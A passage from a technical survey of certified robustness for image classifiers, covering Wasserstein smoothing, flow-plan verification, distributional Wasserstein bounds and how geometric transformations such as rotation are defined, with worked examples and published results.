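As a baseline, Levine and Feizi added Laplace noise of the same standard deviation directly to the pixels and converted the resulting l_1 certificate into a W1 certificate, since the l_1 difference is at most twice W1. They trained a separate base classifier for each kind and level of noise. The median radius in the table is the largest radius at which at least half of the MNIST test digits have a certificate for the correct label.

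| σ | Flow noise: accuracy | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Pixel noise: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

The best median radius is 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise. At σ = 0.005, the flow-noise median is 0.0101, which is the ceiling of 2.03σ set by the number of samples. The classifier therefore labeled all 10,000 noisy copies correctly for at least half of the digits. At σ = 0.02, the labels agree less often and the radius shrinks again.

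In an average digit, a certified radius of 0.0132 covers attacks that move the equivalent of 1.3 white pixels by one position. Rotation adds a Wasserstein distance of about 0.1 per degree, so the certificate covers rotations of roughly an eighth of a degree. Shifting the whole digit by one pixel produces a distance 75 times the certified radius.

For colour images, Levine and Feizi add independent noise to the flows within each channel. Because mass can't move between channels, the same proof applies. The radii on CIFAR-10 are much smaller.

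| σ | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.7% | 0.000127 |

The best radius for photographs is about 59 times smaller than for MNIST digits, but much of that difference comes from normalisation. In an average photograph, a radius of 0.000223 lets an attacker move about a third of one full channel value by one step. Measured this way, the certificate for digits is only about four times as large. It also comes with a smaller loss of accuracy, as the best setting for digits still classifies 98% correctly, compared with fewer than 78% for the best setting for photographs.

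### Why flow noise does less damage

For the same σ and p, the flow certificate is only √2 times as large as the converted pixel certificate. At σ = 0.01, however, the median radius is 2.5 times as large, and the rest of the gain comes from a higher p. The median radii imply that the lower bound on p for the median digit was about 0.995 with flow noise and about 0.95 with pixel noise. The base classifier was also more accurate on single noisy images with flow noise (95.0%) than with pixel noise (89.3%).

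Levine and Feizi explain this using the total intensity in a square patch of k × k pixels, which might show whether part of a digit's stroke lies there. Pixel noise adds k² independent terms to the total, so its variance is k²σ², proportional to the patch's area. Flow noise between two pixels inside the patch cancels, because one gains what the other loses. Only noise on the 4k links that cross the patch's edge changes the total, so the variance is 4kσ², proportional to the perimeter.

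The advantage appears only in patches more than four pixels wide. A single pixel away from the border has four links, so flow noise has four times the variance of pixel noise there. The variances are equal in a patch four pixels wide, and in a patch ten pixels wide the variance is 40σ² for flow noise and 100σ² for pixel noise. Flow noise therefore damages fine detail more and coarse shape less, which suits a network recognising digits twenty pixels tall. Levine and Feizi offer this argument as an intuition and didn't test it separately from the accuracy figures.

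### Certified and attacked radii

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier with the projected Sinkhorn attack of Wong and colleagues. They estimated each gradient from 128 noisy copies of the image and classified each attacked image using 10,000 copies, counting an abstention as a success for the attacker. On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The smoothed classifier was more robust than an ordinary network on both datasets. On MNIST, it was also more robust than an adversarially trained network against small perturbations, but less robust against large ones.

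A gap this wide means that the certificate is far too cautious, the attack is too weak, or both. Levine and Feizi called for work on both the certificate and the attack, and later results show that the attack was weak. A stronger attack by Hu and colleagues cut the average radius needed to break an ordinary MNIST network by a factor of 3.3. The difference was larger against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Wong and colleagues. At a radius of about 0.13, that network kept 94% accuracy under the original attack but only 39% under the new one. Even at ten times that radius, the original attack left it at 71%.

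Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report results against a smoothed classifier, so the size of the gap under a strong attack is unknown. If Hu and colleagues' attack improved on the original attack by the same factor of 3.3 against a smoothed classifier, the gap would shrink from 100-fold to about 30-fold. If it improved as much as it did against the adversarially trained network, the gap would fall below 10-fold. The smaller improvement seems more likely, because the adversarially trained network was trained to resist one particular attack and the smoothed classifier wasn't.

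The certified radii look less negligible when compared with the radii that strong attacks need against undefended networks. Wu and colleagues reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 63.4% at radius 0.1 and 13.3% at radius 0.2, so about half of the digits were misclassified at roughly ten times the certified median. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network was only 30.3% accurate under attack at radius 0.001, which is less than five times the certified median for that dataset.

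### A tighter bound from the same votes

Part of the remaining gap comes from the proof. The likelihood-ratio argument assumes that the top label's probability falls and another label's rises, each by the largest possible factor. In the worked case, that factor is 14.1 at the certified radius, so the top label's probability would fall from 0.995 to 0.07 and the other label's would rise from 0.005 to 0.07. But the probabilities of all labels must add up to 1, and here they add up to only 0.14.

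A better argument follows only the probability of not getting the top label. This starts at 1 − p and grows by a factor of at most e^(ρ/b), so the top label keeps its majority as long as (1 − p) × e^(ρ/b) is below one half. The l_1 radius is therefore −b ln(2(1 − p)). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) lists this radius for Laplace noise, and *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives it by a different route. Both state it for ordinary l_1 balls, but it holds for any base classifier, including one that takes flow plans as input. Converted to W1 with the l_2 ground distance, it becomes

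ρ₂ = (σ/2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, this gives 0.0230 instead of 0.0132. Because the radius depends only on σ and p, we can convert the published medians without new experiments. The best median rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. The pixel-noise baseline also rises, to about 0.011, so flow noise still has a twofold advantage.

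If each entry's noise is instead uniform between −λ and λ, the l_1 radius is 2λ(p − ½), a formula also listed in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. At equal standard deviation, this radius is larger than the improved Laplace radius when p is below about 0.94, so uniform noise is better suited to high noise levels and closer votes. Using it for W1 would require training new base classifiers on uniform flow noise, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

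*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a deterministic certificate for ordinary l_1 balls. The method draws a splitting point s for each pixel uniformly between 0 and 2λ, cuts the range from 0 to 1 at s, and replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. Changing a pixel by d affects its replacement value only if s falls between the old and new values, which has probability d/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that an attack changes any of the replacement values is at most its l_1 norm divided by 2λ. The splitting points for different pixels don't need to be independent, so one number can determine all of them. For 8-bit images that number has few possible values, so the classifier can average over all of them, which removes the sampling error.

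The paper mentions Wasserstein attacks only in a footnote, and its method doesn't transfer directly to two-dimensional flows. With additive noise, every plan for an image gives the same distribution of noisy images. Splitting noise rounds the plan's entries, so two plans for the same image can lead to different predictions. A classifier would need a rule that picks one plan per image and always picks nearby plans for nearby images. This problem doesn't arise in one dimension, where each image has only one plan.

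### Folding flows into the first layer

Wegel and colleagues use flow plans to certify the original network instead of a smoothed one. Their starting point is that applying a plan to a fixed reference image R is an affine map,

Δ(R, δ) = R + Aδ,

where each column of the matrix A has one −1 and one +1, for the two pixels that the flow connects. For a row of three pixels, the columns are (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1).

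Most image networks also begin with an affine map, Wx + b. Substituting R + Aδ for x gives WAδ + (WR + b), which is affine in δ. We can therefore turn a network that takes images into one that takes flow plans by replacing its first weight matrix with WA and its first bias with WR + b. The later layers stay the same.

To certify an image, Wegel and colleagues take any one of the infinitely many plans that lead to it from R and pass the new network and the plan to an existing l_1 verifier. If the verifier proves that the new network's answer is constant on the l_1 ball of radius ε around this plan, the original network's answer is constant on the W1 ball of radius ε around the image. This follows because, by the lemma, every image in the W1 ball has at least one plan in the l_1 ball, and the new network gives that plan the same label as the original network gives the image.

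Treating the flows as the input also supplies the neuron ranges that Wong and colleagues lacked. In the new first layer, the weight on a flow between two pixels is the difference between the old weights on those pixels. Over an l_1 ball of radius ε, a first-layer neuron can therefore move from its central value by at most ε times the largest difference between the weights of adjacent pixels. This range accounts for the attacker having a single budget for the whole image. A verifier that uses linear relaxation can then bound the later layers in terms of the flows, as it would for any l_1 ball.

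For a linear classifier, the certified radius is the margin divided by the largest difference between the weights of neighbouring pixels, where a pixel's weight is its effect on the margin. If the weights vary smoothly across the image, moving mass by one pixel reduces the margin only slightly, even when the weights are large.

### Plans that lead to no image

The l_1 ball around a plan also contains plans that take mass from pixels that have none. The results have negative pixel values, so they aren't valid images, but the verifier still has to prove that the network labels them correctly. Such plans are very common for MNIST digits because most of the pixels are black. Wegel and colleagues note that a randomly chosen plan has almost no chance of producing a valid image.

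Suppose a linear classifier on three pixels has the margin x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃ − 1.2. At the image (0.5, 0.5, 0) the margin is 0.3. The largest difference between neighbouring weights is 3, so the certified radius is 0.1. An attack at this radius would move 0.1 from the third pixel to the second and give (0.5, 0.6, −0.1), which is not a valid image because pixel values can't be negative. The smallest valid attack moves 0.3 from the second pixel to the first and gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), so the true radius is 0.3.

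The condition R + Aδ ≥ 0, one linear inequality per pixel, excludes the impossible plans. The l_1 ball is also defined by linear inequalities, so the remaining set is a convex polytope, and any verifier that accepts polytopes can use it. On a linear MNIST classifier, Wegel and colleagues found that adding the condition raised the certified radius of an example digit by a factor of about 1.6. Verification is slower, however, because a formula gives the minimum of a linear function over an l_1 ball, while finding the minimum over the polytope requires solving an optimisation problem.

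If the verifier is complete for polytopes, the resulting radius is exact. Let ε be the W1 distance from the image to the nearest misclassified image. The lemma gives a plan for that misclassified image at l_1 distance ε, so the verifier cannot certify a larger radius. Every valid plan at a smaller distance produces an image closer than ε, which the network labels correctly, so the verifier will certify every radius below ε. Without the extra inequalities, a misclassified non-image may lie closer than ε, so even a complete l_1 verifier gives an incomplete Wasserstein certificate.

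Wegel and colleagues exclude images with negative pixel values but allow pixels brighter than white, while the constrained ball of Hu and colleagues excludes both. Any certificate for Wegel and colleagues' larger set therefore also covers the constrained ball, but an exact radius for the constrained ball would need a second inequality per pixel, also linear.

### The choice of reference image

Wegel and colleagues also tested whether the choice of reference image R affects the radius, using six references: two random images, two with all the mass on one pixel, and two MNIST digits. They certified a three-layer, fully connected network on 100 MNIST digits with FROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds. The average radius hardly changed between references, but the radius for individual digits often differed markedly. They therefore suggest computing the radius with several references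 and keeping the largest, which is sound because each radius is a valid certificate.

These differences are puzzling because the choice of reference R should not matter, whether the verifier is complete or incomplete. If a plan leads from R to the image x, changing that plan by η produces x + Aη for any R, so the verifier checks the same function on the same l_1 ball every time. The differences probably come from numerical details, such as where FROWN's search for good linear bounds starts and stops. This equivalence also means we can use the image itself as the reference, with a plan of all zeros, and skip the transport problem that Wegel and colleagues solve to find a plan for each digit.

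### How large the deterministic radii are

Wegel and colleagues compared their certified radii for a three-layer network with those of Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier, for which they chose a base classifier with a similar accuracy of about 98%. The three-layer network's radii were about four times as large. Levine and Feizi's base classifier had that accuracy at σ = 0.005, where the median radius was 0.0101, so a fourfold increase would be about 0.04, equivalent to moving four white pixels by one step.

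They don't claim their guarantees are better in general. FROWN's bounds become much looser as a network gets deeper, while the smoothing certificate doesn't depend on depth.

The factor of four may be too high for other reasons as well. Wegel and colleagues certify W1 with the l_1 ground distance, but they compare their results with Levine and Feizi's published radii for l_2 and don't mention a conversion. If they made none, the real factor is about 2.8. The smoothed classifier was also at its sampling ceiling at σ = 0.005. With the tighter formula, the same votes would give a median of about 0.019, which would reduce the factor to about 1.5. The deterministic method's certificates do hold with certainty, and it needs no noisy copies at prediction time.

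### Time series and later work

Wang and colleagues adapted Wasserstein smoothing to heartbeat recordings in 2023. A recording is one-dimensional, so its flow plan is unique and there is no second ground distance to convert to. The perimeter argument is also stronger in one dimension, because flow noise changes the total over a stretch of k time steps only at its two ends. The variance of that total is 2σ² for any k, compared with kσ² when noise is added to each value.

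The results were nonetheless modest. With σ = 0.01, almost all recordings were certified at radii below 0.01, and the certified share fell as the radius grew. In a second test, Wang and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.1 to recordings already altered by a successful attack. This restored some accuracy for small perturbations but little beyond a distance of about 0.06. They describe the success as limited and call for certificates designed for time series.

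Their certified shares at larger radii also need caution, because they averaged the network's scores over only 100 noisy copies and don't describe a confidence bound. With 100 copies, no valid lower bound on p at 95% confidence can exceed 0.970, which at σ = 0.01 allows a radius of at most 0.012 with their formula. Their plots of certified accuracy extend past a radius of about 0.1, where 100 samples can't support a certificate.

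Little further work has followed. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites Levine and Feizi's method as the extension of smoothing to Wasserstein attacks. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) cites a related certificate for graph classification under a variant of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one object with those within another. Wegel and colleagues had suggested a similar extension for images, combining flow plans with certificates for geometric transformations. No such certificate appears to have been published, nor any certified W1 radius for images larger than those in CIFAR-10.

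## Wasserstein balls around the data distribution

Many papers on "Wasserstein robustness" use the same mathematics to move probability between whole images rather than intensity between pixels. Let P be the distribution of labelled images, and let Q be a different distribution, such as the pictures that the same camera takes in winter. A transport plan now pairs images from P with images from Q, and W1 between P and Q is the lowest average distance between paired images that any plan achieves. Papers usually set the distance between images with different labels to infinity, so an adversary can change the pictures but not their labels.

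The distance between two images is usually an ordinary l_p norm, so shifting the white bar by one pixel still counts as a large change.

A guarantee for a ball around P bounds the average loss or the accuracy under every distribution Q in the ball, but it does not certify the prediction on any particular image. In a test set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, an average l_2 budget of 0.1 lets an adversary move one image by 1,000 and leave the others alone. This is enough to turn that image into any other, since no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart.

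### Spending the budget on a few images

Suppose a dataset has two images, A and B, each with probability ½, and a classifier labels both correctly. The nearest misclassified image to A is 0.2 away, and the nearest to B is 1 away. If an adversary can move each image by at most 0.1, accuracy stays at 100%. A W1 ball of radius 0.1 instead limits the average movement to 0.1, so the adversary can move A by 0.2 and leave B alone, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

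With a radius of 0.3, replacing A with a misclassified picture every time uses 0.1 and leaves 0.2 for B. That is enough to replace B with a misclassified picture 40% of the time, so accuracy falls to 30%. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which the adversary attacks the images closest to misclassification first and stops when the radius is used up. The allocation is easy to compute once the distances are known, but finding them exactly for a neural network is as hard as the per-image verification problem.

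A W_p ball of radius ε limits the average p-th power of the distance moved to ε^p, so a larger p restricts long moves more. At radius 0.1, the adversary in the example can break A with total probability (0.1/0.2)^p, which leaves an accuracy of 50% for W1, 75% for W2 and 87.5% for W3. In the limit, the W∞ distance is the longest move in the plan, so no image can move farther than ε. This recovers the usual per-image adversary, and *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) proves the equivalence up to an arbitrarily small increase in the radius. The worst-case loss at a fixed radius never increases with p, so an accuracy guarantee for W1 also holds against the per-image adversary.

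Le and colleagues measured the difference on one network for each of three datasets, using the l_∞ distance between images. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they compared.

| Dataset and radius | No attack | W∞ | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

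Although these figures are upper limits from attacks, they show that a standard radius for per-image robustness is far too large for a useful W1 guarantee on these networks.

### Putting a price on distance

Bounding the worst case directly would mean searching over all distributions in the ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace that search with a separate problem for each image. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on image x, with its label held fixed, and let c(x′, x) be the cost of changing x into x′. For a price λ on this cost, define the penalised loss as

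φ_λ(x) = the maximum over all x′ of ℓ(x′) − λ c(x′, x).

If the adversary's average cost may not exceed ρ, then

worst-case expected loss = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E[φ_λ(x)],

where E is the average over the original distribution.

The right-hand side is an upper bound because, by the definition of φ_λ, the loss after any change to an image x is at most φ_λ(x) plus λ times the transport cost of the change. The average transport cost is at most ρ, so the average loss is at most E[φ_λ(x)] + λρ. Every λ therefore gives a valid bound, and by the duality theorem the best λ gives the exact worst case.

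In the two-image example, count each mistake as a loss of 1 and use the distance itself as the cost, with ρ = 0.3. At λ = 1, attacking A gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and attacking B gains nothing, so the bound is 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.7. This is exactly the 70% error found above. A price of 0.5 gives 0.85 and a price of 2 gives 0.9, both valid but looser. (The theorem assumes a continuous loss, which counting mistakes is not, but the two sides still agree here.)

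The remaining difficulty is computing the maximum inside φ_λ. A neural network's loss can have many peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. The computed φ_λ would then be too small, and the result would no longer be an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring the loss to be smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved. The loss then curves upward at a rate of at most L. If the cost curves upward at a rate of at least 1 and λ is greater than L, subtracting λ times the cost from the loss gives a function that curves downward everywhere. This function has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

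This condition excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner maximisation is NP-hard for ReLU networks and use the smooth ELU activation instead. The condition also favours small perturbations, because it holds only when the penalty λ is large, which makes λρ large unless ρ is small. They acknowledge that for larger ρ their training method becomes a heuristic like the others.

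### From the sample to the population

The distribution that matters is usually unknown, and only n examples from it are available. The population certificate of Sinha and colleagues covers distributions near the unknown one. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of the sample,

worst-case expected loss ≤ λρ + (average of φ_λ over the sample) + ε_n(t),

for all network weights, all budgets ρ and all prices λ at once. The error term ε_n(t) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the class of networks. For a network with d weights it scales roughly as √(d/n), which is above 1 whenever there are more weights than training images. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may make the bound too large for security-critical use.

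The experiments leave out the error term. On two-dimensional synthetic data and on MNIST, the rest of the bound stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss. It was nearly tight on the synthetic data around the level of robustness achieved in training. On MNIST, the penalised problem had the required curvature at 98% of the training images, so the argument that gradient ascent finds the true peak doesn't cover the other 2%. The plots support the method but don't prove that the MNIST network is robust.

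Applying the duality to the test set gives a narrower guarantee with no sampling error. It bounds the average loss under every distribution within ρ of the empirical distribution of the test images. The bound does not cover new images, and it still requires the inner maximisation to be solved exactly.

Both versions bound the loss, while users mostly care about accuracy. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on every misclassified image, so a worst-case average loss of 0.1 implies that at most 14.4% of images are misclassified. This bound can be very loose, and a classifier with a lower loss can even have lower accuracy. With ten labels, a classifier that always scores the correct label barely above the other nine has a loss of almost ln 10, or 2.3, but classifies every image correctly. One that always ties the correct label with a single wrong label, and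 gives the rest very low scores, has a loss of about 0.69 but is wrong on every image if ties count as errors. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur at every positive radius and for every W_p. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower loss under their attacks had the lower accuracy.

### Bounding accuracy by smoothing

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds accuracy directly and does not require the network to be smooth. Its classifier makes one randomly perturbed copy of the input and returns the base classifier's answer on that copy. Prediction takes a single pass through the network because there is no majority vote, but the answer for a given image may vary between runs.

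The proof needs a limit on how easily anyone could tell the noisy copies of two images apart. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that for images at distance d, the total variation between their noisy copies is at most ψ(d), where ψ is increasing and concave, meaning that each further unit of distance adds no more than the last. Then a shift of W1 size ε changes accuracy by at most ψ(ε):

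1. Take a transport plan that pairs each original image with a shifted image of the same label, at an average distance of at most ε.
2. For a pair at distance d, the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d), because "the answer is correct" is an event.
3. Average over all pairs. Since ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance, and so at most ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and l_2 distance,

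ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and a shift of 0.5 lowers it by at most 38. In the two-image example, a shift of 0.1 lowered the unsmoothed classifier's accuracy by 50 points, because its accuracy on A dropped from 1 to 0 at a sharp boundary. Adding noise makes accuracy change gradually across that boundary, and ψ limits how fast it can change.

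The bound depends only on the average accuracy before the shift, so it can be pessimistic. Suppose the base classifier is correct on 99% of the noisy copies of every image, with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. If each image moves by σ, accuracy falls by about 8 points. An adversary that can split the same average budget unevenly does the most damage by moving about 30% of the images by 3.3σ each, which lowers accuracy by about 25 points. The formula gives a bound of 38 points in both cases.

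Kumar and colleagues use random samples to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the accuracy before the shift, and use this bound in place of the true accuracy. They certified a CIFAR-10 network for the whole distribution in about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues certify each image separately, which takes 100,000 samples per image.

In one experiment, the adversary attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network but skipped any image that needed a change above a chosen threshold. The network's accuracy fell far below the smoothed classifier's guaranteed accuracy. If someone slightly alters a published dataset to make it useless for training, the same bound uses the smoothed classifier's accuracy on the altered distribution to guarantee a minimum accuracy on clean images.

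### Shifts measured in transformation parameters

Kumar and colleagues also apply this proof when the distance between two images is not a pixel norm but the size of the smallest parameter change that turns one into the other, such as a change in colour balance. The distance is infinite if no such change exists. Adding noise to the parameters gives the same guarantee as adding noise to the pixels, provided that two transformations in a row equal one transformation with the sum of their parameters. Images that look very different can be close under this distance.

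They tested three kinds of shift on CIFAR-10:

- A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate powers of two and rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. With Gaussian noise on the three exponents, the guaranteed accuracy falls with ε according to the erf formula. A variant that keeps one randomly chosen channel guarantees 87.1% for any ε, because the rescaling cancels any change to the strength of a single channel.
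- A hue shift rotates every pixel's hue by the same angle. The noise they chose looks the same after any rotation of the hues, so the guaranteed accuracy doesn't depend on ε here either.
- For changes in brightness and saturation, they use uniform noise between 0 and a on each parameter, which gives ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1). An average shift of a tenth of a therefore costs at most 10 points.

These guarantees require every shifted image to be an exact transformation of an original. Winter photographs also differ from summer ones in snow and shadows, so the distance between them would be infinite. Kumar and colleagues say their distances may not suit changes in weather.

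The argument could also combine the two kinds of Wasserstein ball. Laplace noise of scale b on local flow plans satisfies the condition with ψ(ε) = 1 − e^(−ε/(2b)), where ε is the average W1 distance between paired images under the l_1 ground distance. This holds because two Laplace densities of scale b with centers t apart overlap by e^(−t/(2b)), and the joint densities overlap by at least the product of the entries' overlaps. The result would bound the accuracy lost when intensity moves by different amounts in different images. Kumar and colleagues did not test this case.

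### Estimates, training methods and newer bounds

Later work has mostly looked for quantities that are cheaper to compute on large networks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, approximate the worst-case loss by its slope at radius zero. If V is the average loss and Υ is an average size of its gradient (the root mean square for W2), the worst-case loss at radius ε is V + εΥ plus an error that vanishes faster than ε. With W as the average loss on misclassified images, they estimate that the network keeps at least

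1 − εΥ/(W − V)

of its original accuracy, again up to a vanishing error. For example, with W − V = 2, Υ = 10 and ε = 0.03, the estimate is 85%.

This is an asymptotic estimate, not a bound at any stated radius, because the size of its error is unknown. The derivation also assumes that attacks inside a small ball rarely succeed. For per-image attacks at 8/255, the estimated lower bound on accuracy for some networks was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack, so the estimate was wrong there. Its advantage is speed. Computing it together with an upper estimate took 0.17 to 1.46 seconds for 100 images, depending on the network, while a standard suite of attacks took 175 to 2,369 seconds.

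The follow-up, *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), proposes only a training method. It takes networks that are already robust to per-image attacks and trains them for up to 20 more epochs against a W2 adversary. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a W2 attack rose for all five networks, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points, with the largest gain from 43.76% to 53.42%. The three networks originally trained with large additional datasets lost 1.43 to 3.05 points against per-image attacks. All of these accuracies were measured with a 20-step attack.

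Chu gives a true upper bound that holds at every radius and doesn't require a smooth loss. For each distance t, Chu takes the largest increase in loss that moving any one image in the dataset by at most t can cause, and then takes the lowest concave curve on or above these values. For W1, the curve's height at ε bounds the increase in average loss, by the same averaging argument that Kumar and colleagues use for ψ.

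In the two-image example, the largest increase is 0 below a distance of 0.2 and 1 from there on, so the concave curve rises linearly to 1 at 0.2 and then stays flat. At radius 0.1 the curve gives an error of 50%, which is the true worst case. At radius 0.3 it gives 100%, above the true worst case of 70%, because it applies A's threshold of 0.2 to B as well. In a large test set, one correctly classified image very close to a boundary would push the bound on the error rate to 100% at almost any radius. The method is therefore better suited to losses that rise gradually.

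Computing the curve exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu builds a looser one layer by layer. For sigmoid and tanh activations, the looser curve improves on the older bound, which multiplies ε by the loss's maximum slope. For linear layers, ReLUs and cross-entropy, it equals the older bound, so it doesn't help an ordinary ReLU classifier. Chu compares the bounds on a small tanh network that predicts travel times in Madrid from map coordinates. The MNIST experiments measure the gap between training and test accuracy and don't report certified accuracy.

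*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) connects this work to network verification by turning a proven limit on how fast the loss can change with the input into a bound on the average loss after a shift. The user must either choose the radius in advance or supply a valid upper confidence bound on it from data. The result also assumes that the relation between images and labels stays the same, because unlabelled images from the new distribution cannot show whether it has changed.

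## How a spatial change to an image is defined

When a camera tilts or someone writes a digit off-centre, the whole picture moves. The Wasserstein balls certified so far are too small to contain most of these changes, so researchers define spatial changes by where pixels move. In some definitions, all the pixels move by one rule with a few parameters, such as the angle of a rotation. In others, each pixel has its own displacement, with limits on how far and how unevenly the pixels may move.

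Researchers had attacked networks with both kinds of change before anyone proved robustness to them. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, trying 775 combinations per image. Ordinary networks correctly classified 99% of MNIST digits, 93% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 76% of ImageNet photographs before the attack. Under the worst combination for each image, accuracy fell to 26%, 3% and 31%, respectively.

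Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, 2018) and Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (*ADef*, 2018) warped images by moving each pixel separately. ADef succeeded on about 99% of the images that ordinary networks had classified correctly. The largest displacement in an image averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST and about 0.6 pixels on ImageNet. Even so, the largest change in an MNIST digit's pixel values averaged about three quarters of the range from black to white, far outside the l_∞ balls of radius 0.1 to 0.3 usually used for MNIST.

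### From coordinates to pixel values

Sending each pixel of an image forward to its new position would leave gaps, because most pixels would land between the points of the grid. Image software works backwards instead. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the point in the original that moves there, and then estimates the original's brightness at that point from the surrounding pixels. If T_κ is the coordinate map with parameter κ and I is the interpolated original,

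new value at (x, y) = I(T_κ⁻¹(x, y)).

With the origin at the centre of the image, the four standard maps have the following inverses, which *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) also uses.

| Transformation | Parameters | Point that supplies the value of pixel (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by angle θ | 1 | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Translation by (v₁, v₂) | 2 | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |
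| Scaling by factor λ | 1 | (x/λ, y/λ) |
| Shearing by factor m | 1 | (x − my, y) |

The usual interpolation rule is bilinear. If p_kl is the original value of the pixel in column k and row l, then

I(u, v) = Σ_kl p_kl × max(0, 1 − |u − k|) × max(0, 1 − |v − l|).

Only the four pixels around the point (u, v) can have a positive weight, and their weights add up to 1.

The threat model is the set of all images that these two steps produce as κ ranges over a stated interval or box, such as all angles from −10° to 10°. A composition applies several coordinate maps in sequence and interpolates once at the end. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) also allows a change in contrast and brightness, which replaces each interpolated value ξ with αξ + β. Combining this change with shearing, rotation and scaling gives five parameters, one for each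 spatial transformation plus α and β.

### One pixel of a rotated bar

Take the five-by-five picture of a white vertical bar again, with columns and rows numbered from −2 to 2, and rotate it anticlockwise by 10°. The pixel at (−1, 1), one step up and to the left of the centre, was black. Since cos 10° is 0.985 and sin 10° is 0.174, its new value comes from the point

(−0.985 + 0.174, 0.174 + 0.985) = (−0.811, 1.158).

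This point lies between columns −1 and 0 and between rows 1 and 2. The weights are 0.811 and 0.189 for the columns, and 0.842 and 0.158 for the rows. Only column 0 is white, so the new value is 0.189 × 0.842 + 0.189 × 0.158 = 0.189, a dark grey.

For any angle θ between 0° and 45°, the same steps give a pixel value of 1 − cos θ + sin θ. This is 0.402 at 20°, 0.634 at 30° and 1 (fully white) at 45°, when the bar lies right across the pixel. From 45° to 90°, the value is 1 + cos θ − sin θ, which falls back to 0 (black) at 90°.

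The value changes continuously with the angle, because the interpolation formulas for two neighbouring grid squares agree along their shared edge. The change is not linear, because the coordinates involve sines and cosines, bilinear interpolation multiplies the horizontal and vertical weights, and the formula changes whenever the source point enters another grid square. The sharp peak at 45° occurs at one of these changes of formula. In a real image the curve can be less regular. Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of an MNIST digit whose value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, so it hardly changes at first and then drops steeply. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-step definition for changes in camera angle. As the camera turns by 10°, one pixel in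 the paper's picture of a stop sign goes from black to white and then to grey.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) identifies this nonlinearity as the reason geometric robustness is much harder to verify than l_p robustness. The rotated versions of a picture form a curve in the space of all images, but verifiers need a convex set. Any convex set that contains both the vertical bar and the same bar turned by 90° also contains their average, a grey cross that no rotation of the bar produces.

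### The angles between the tested ones

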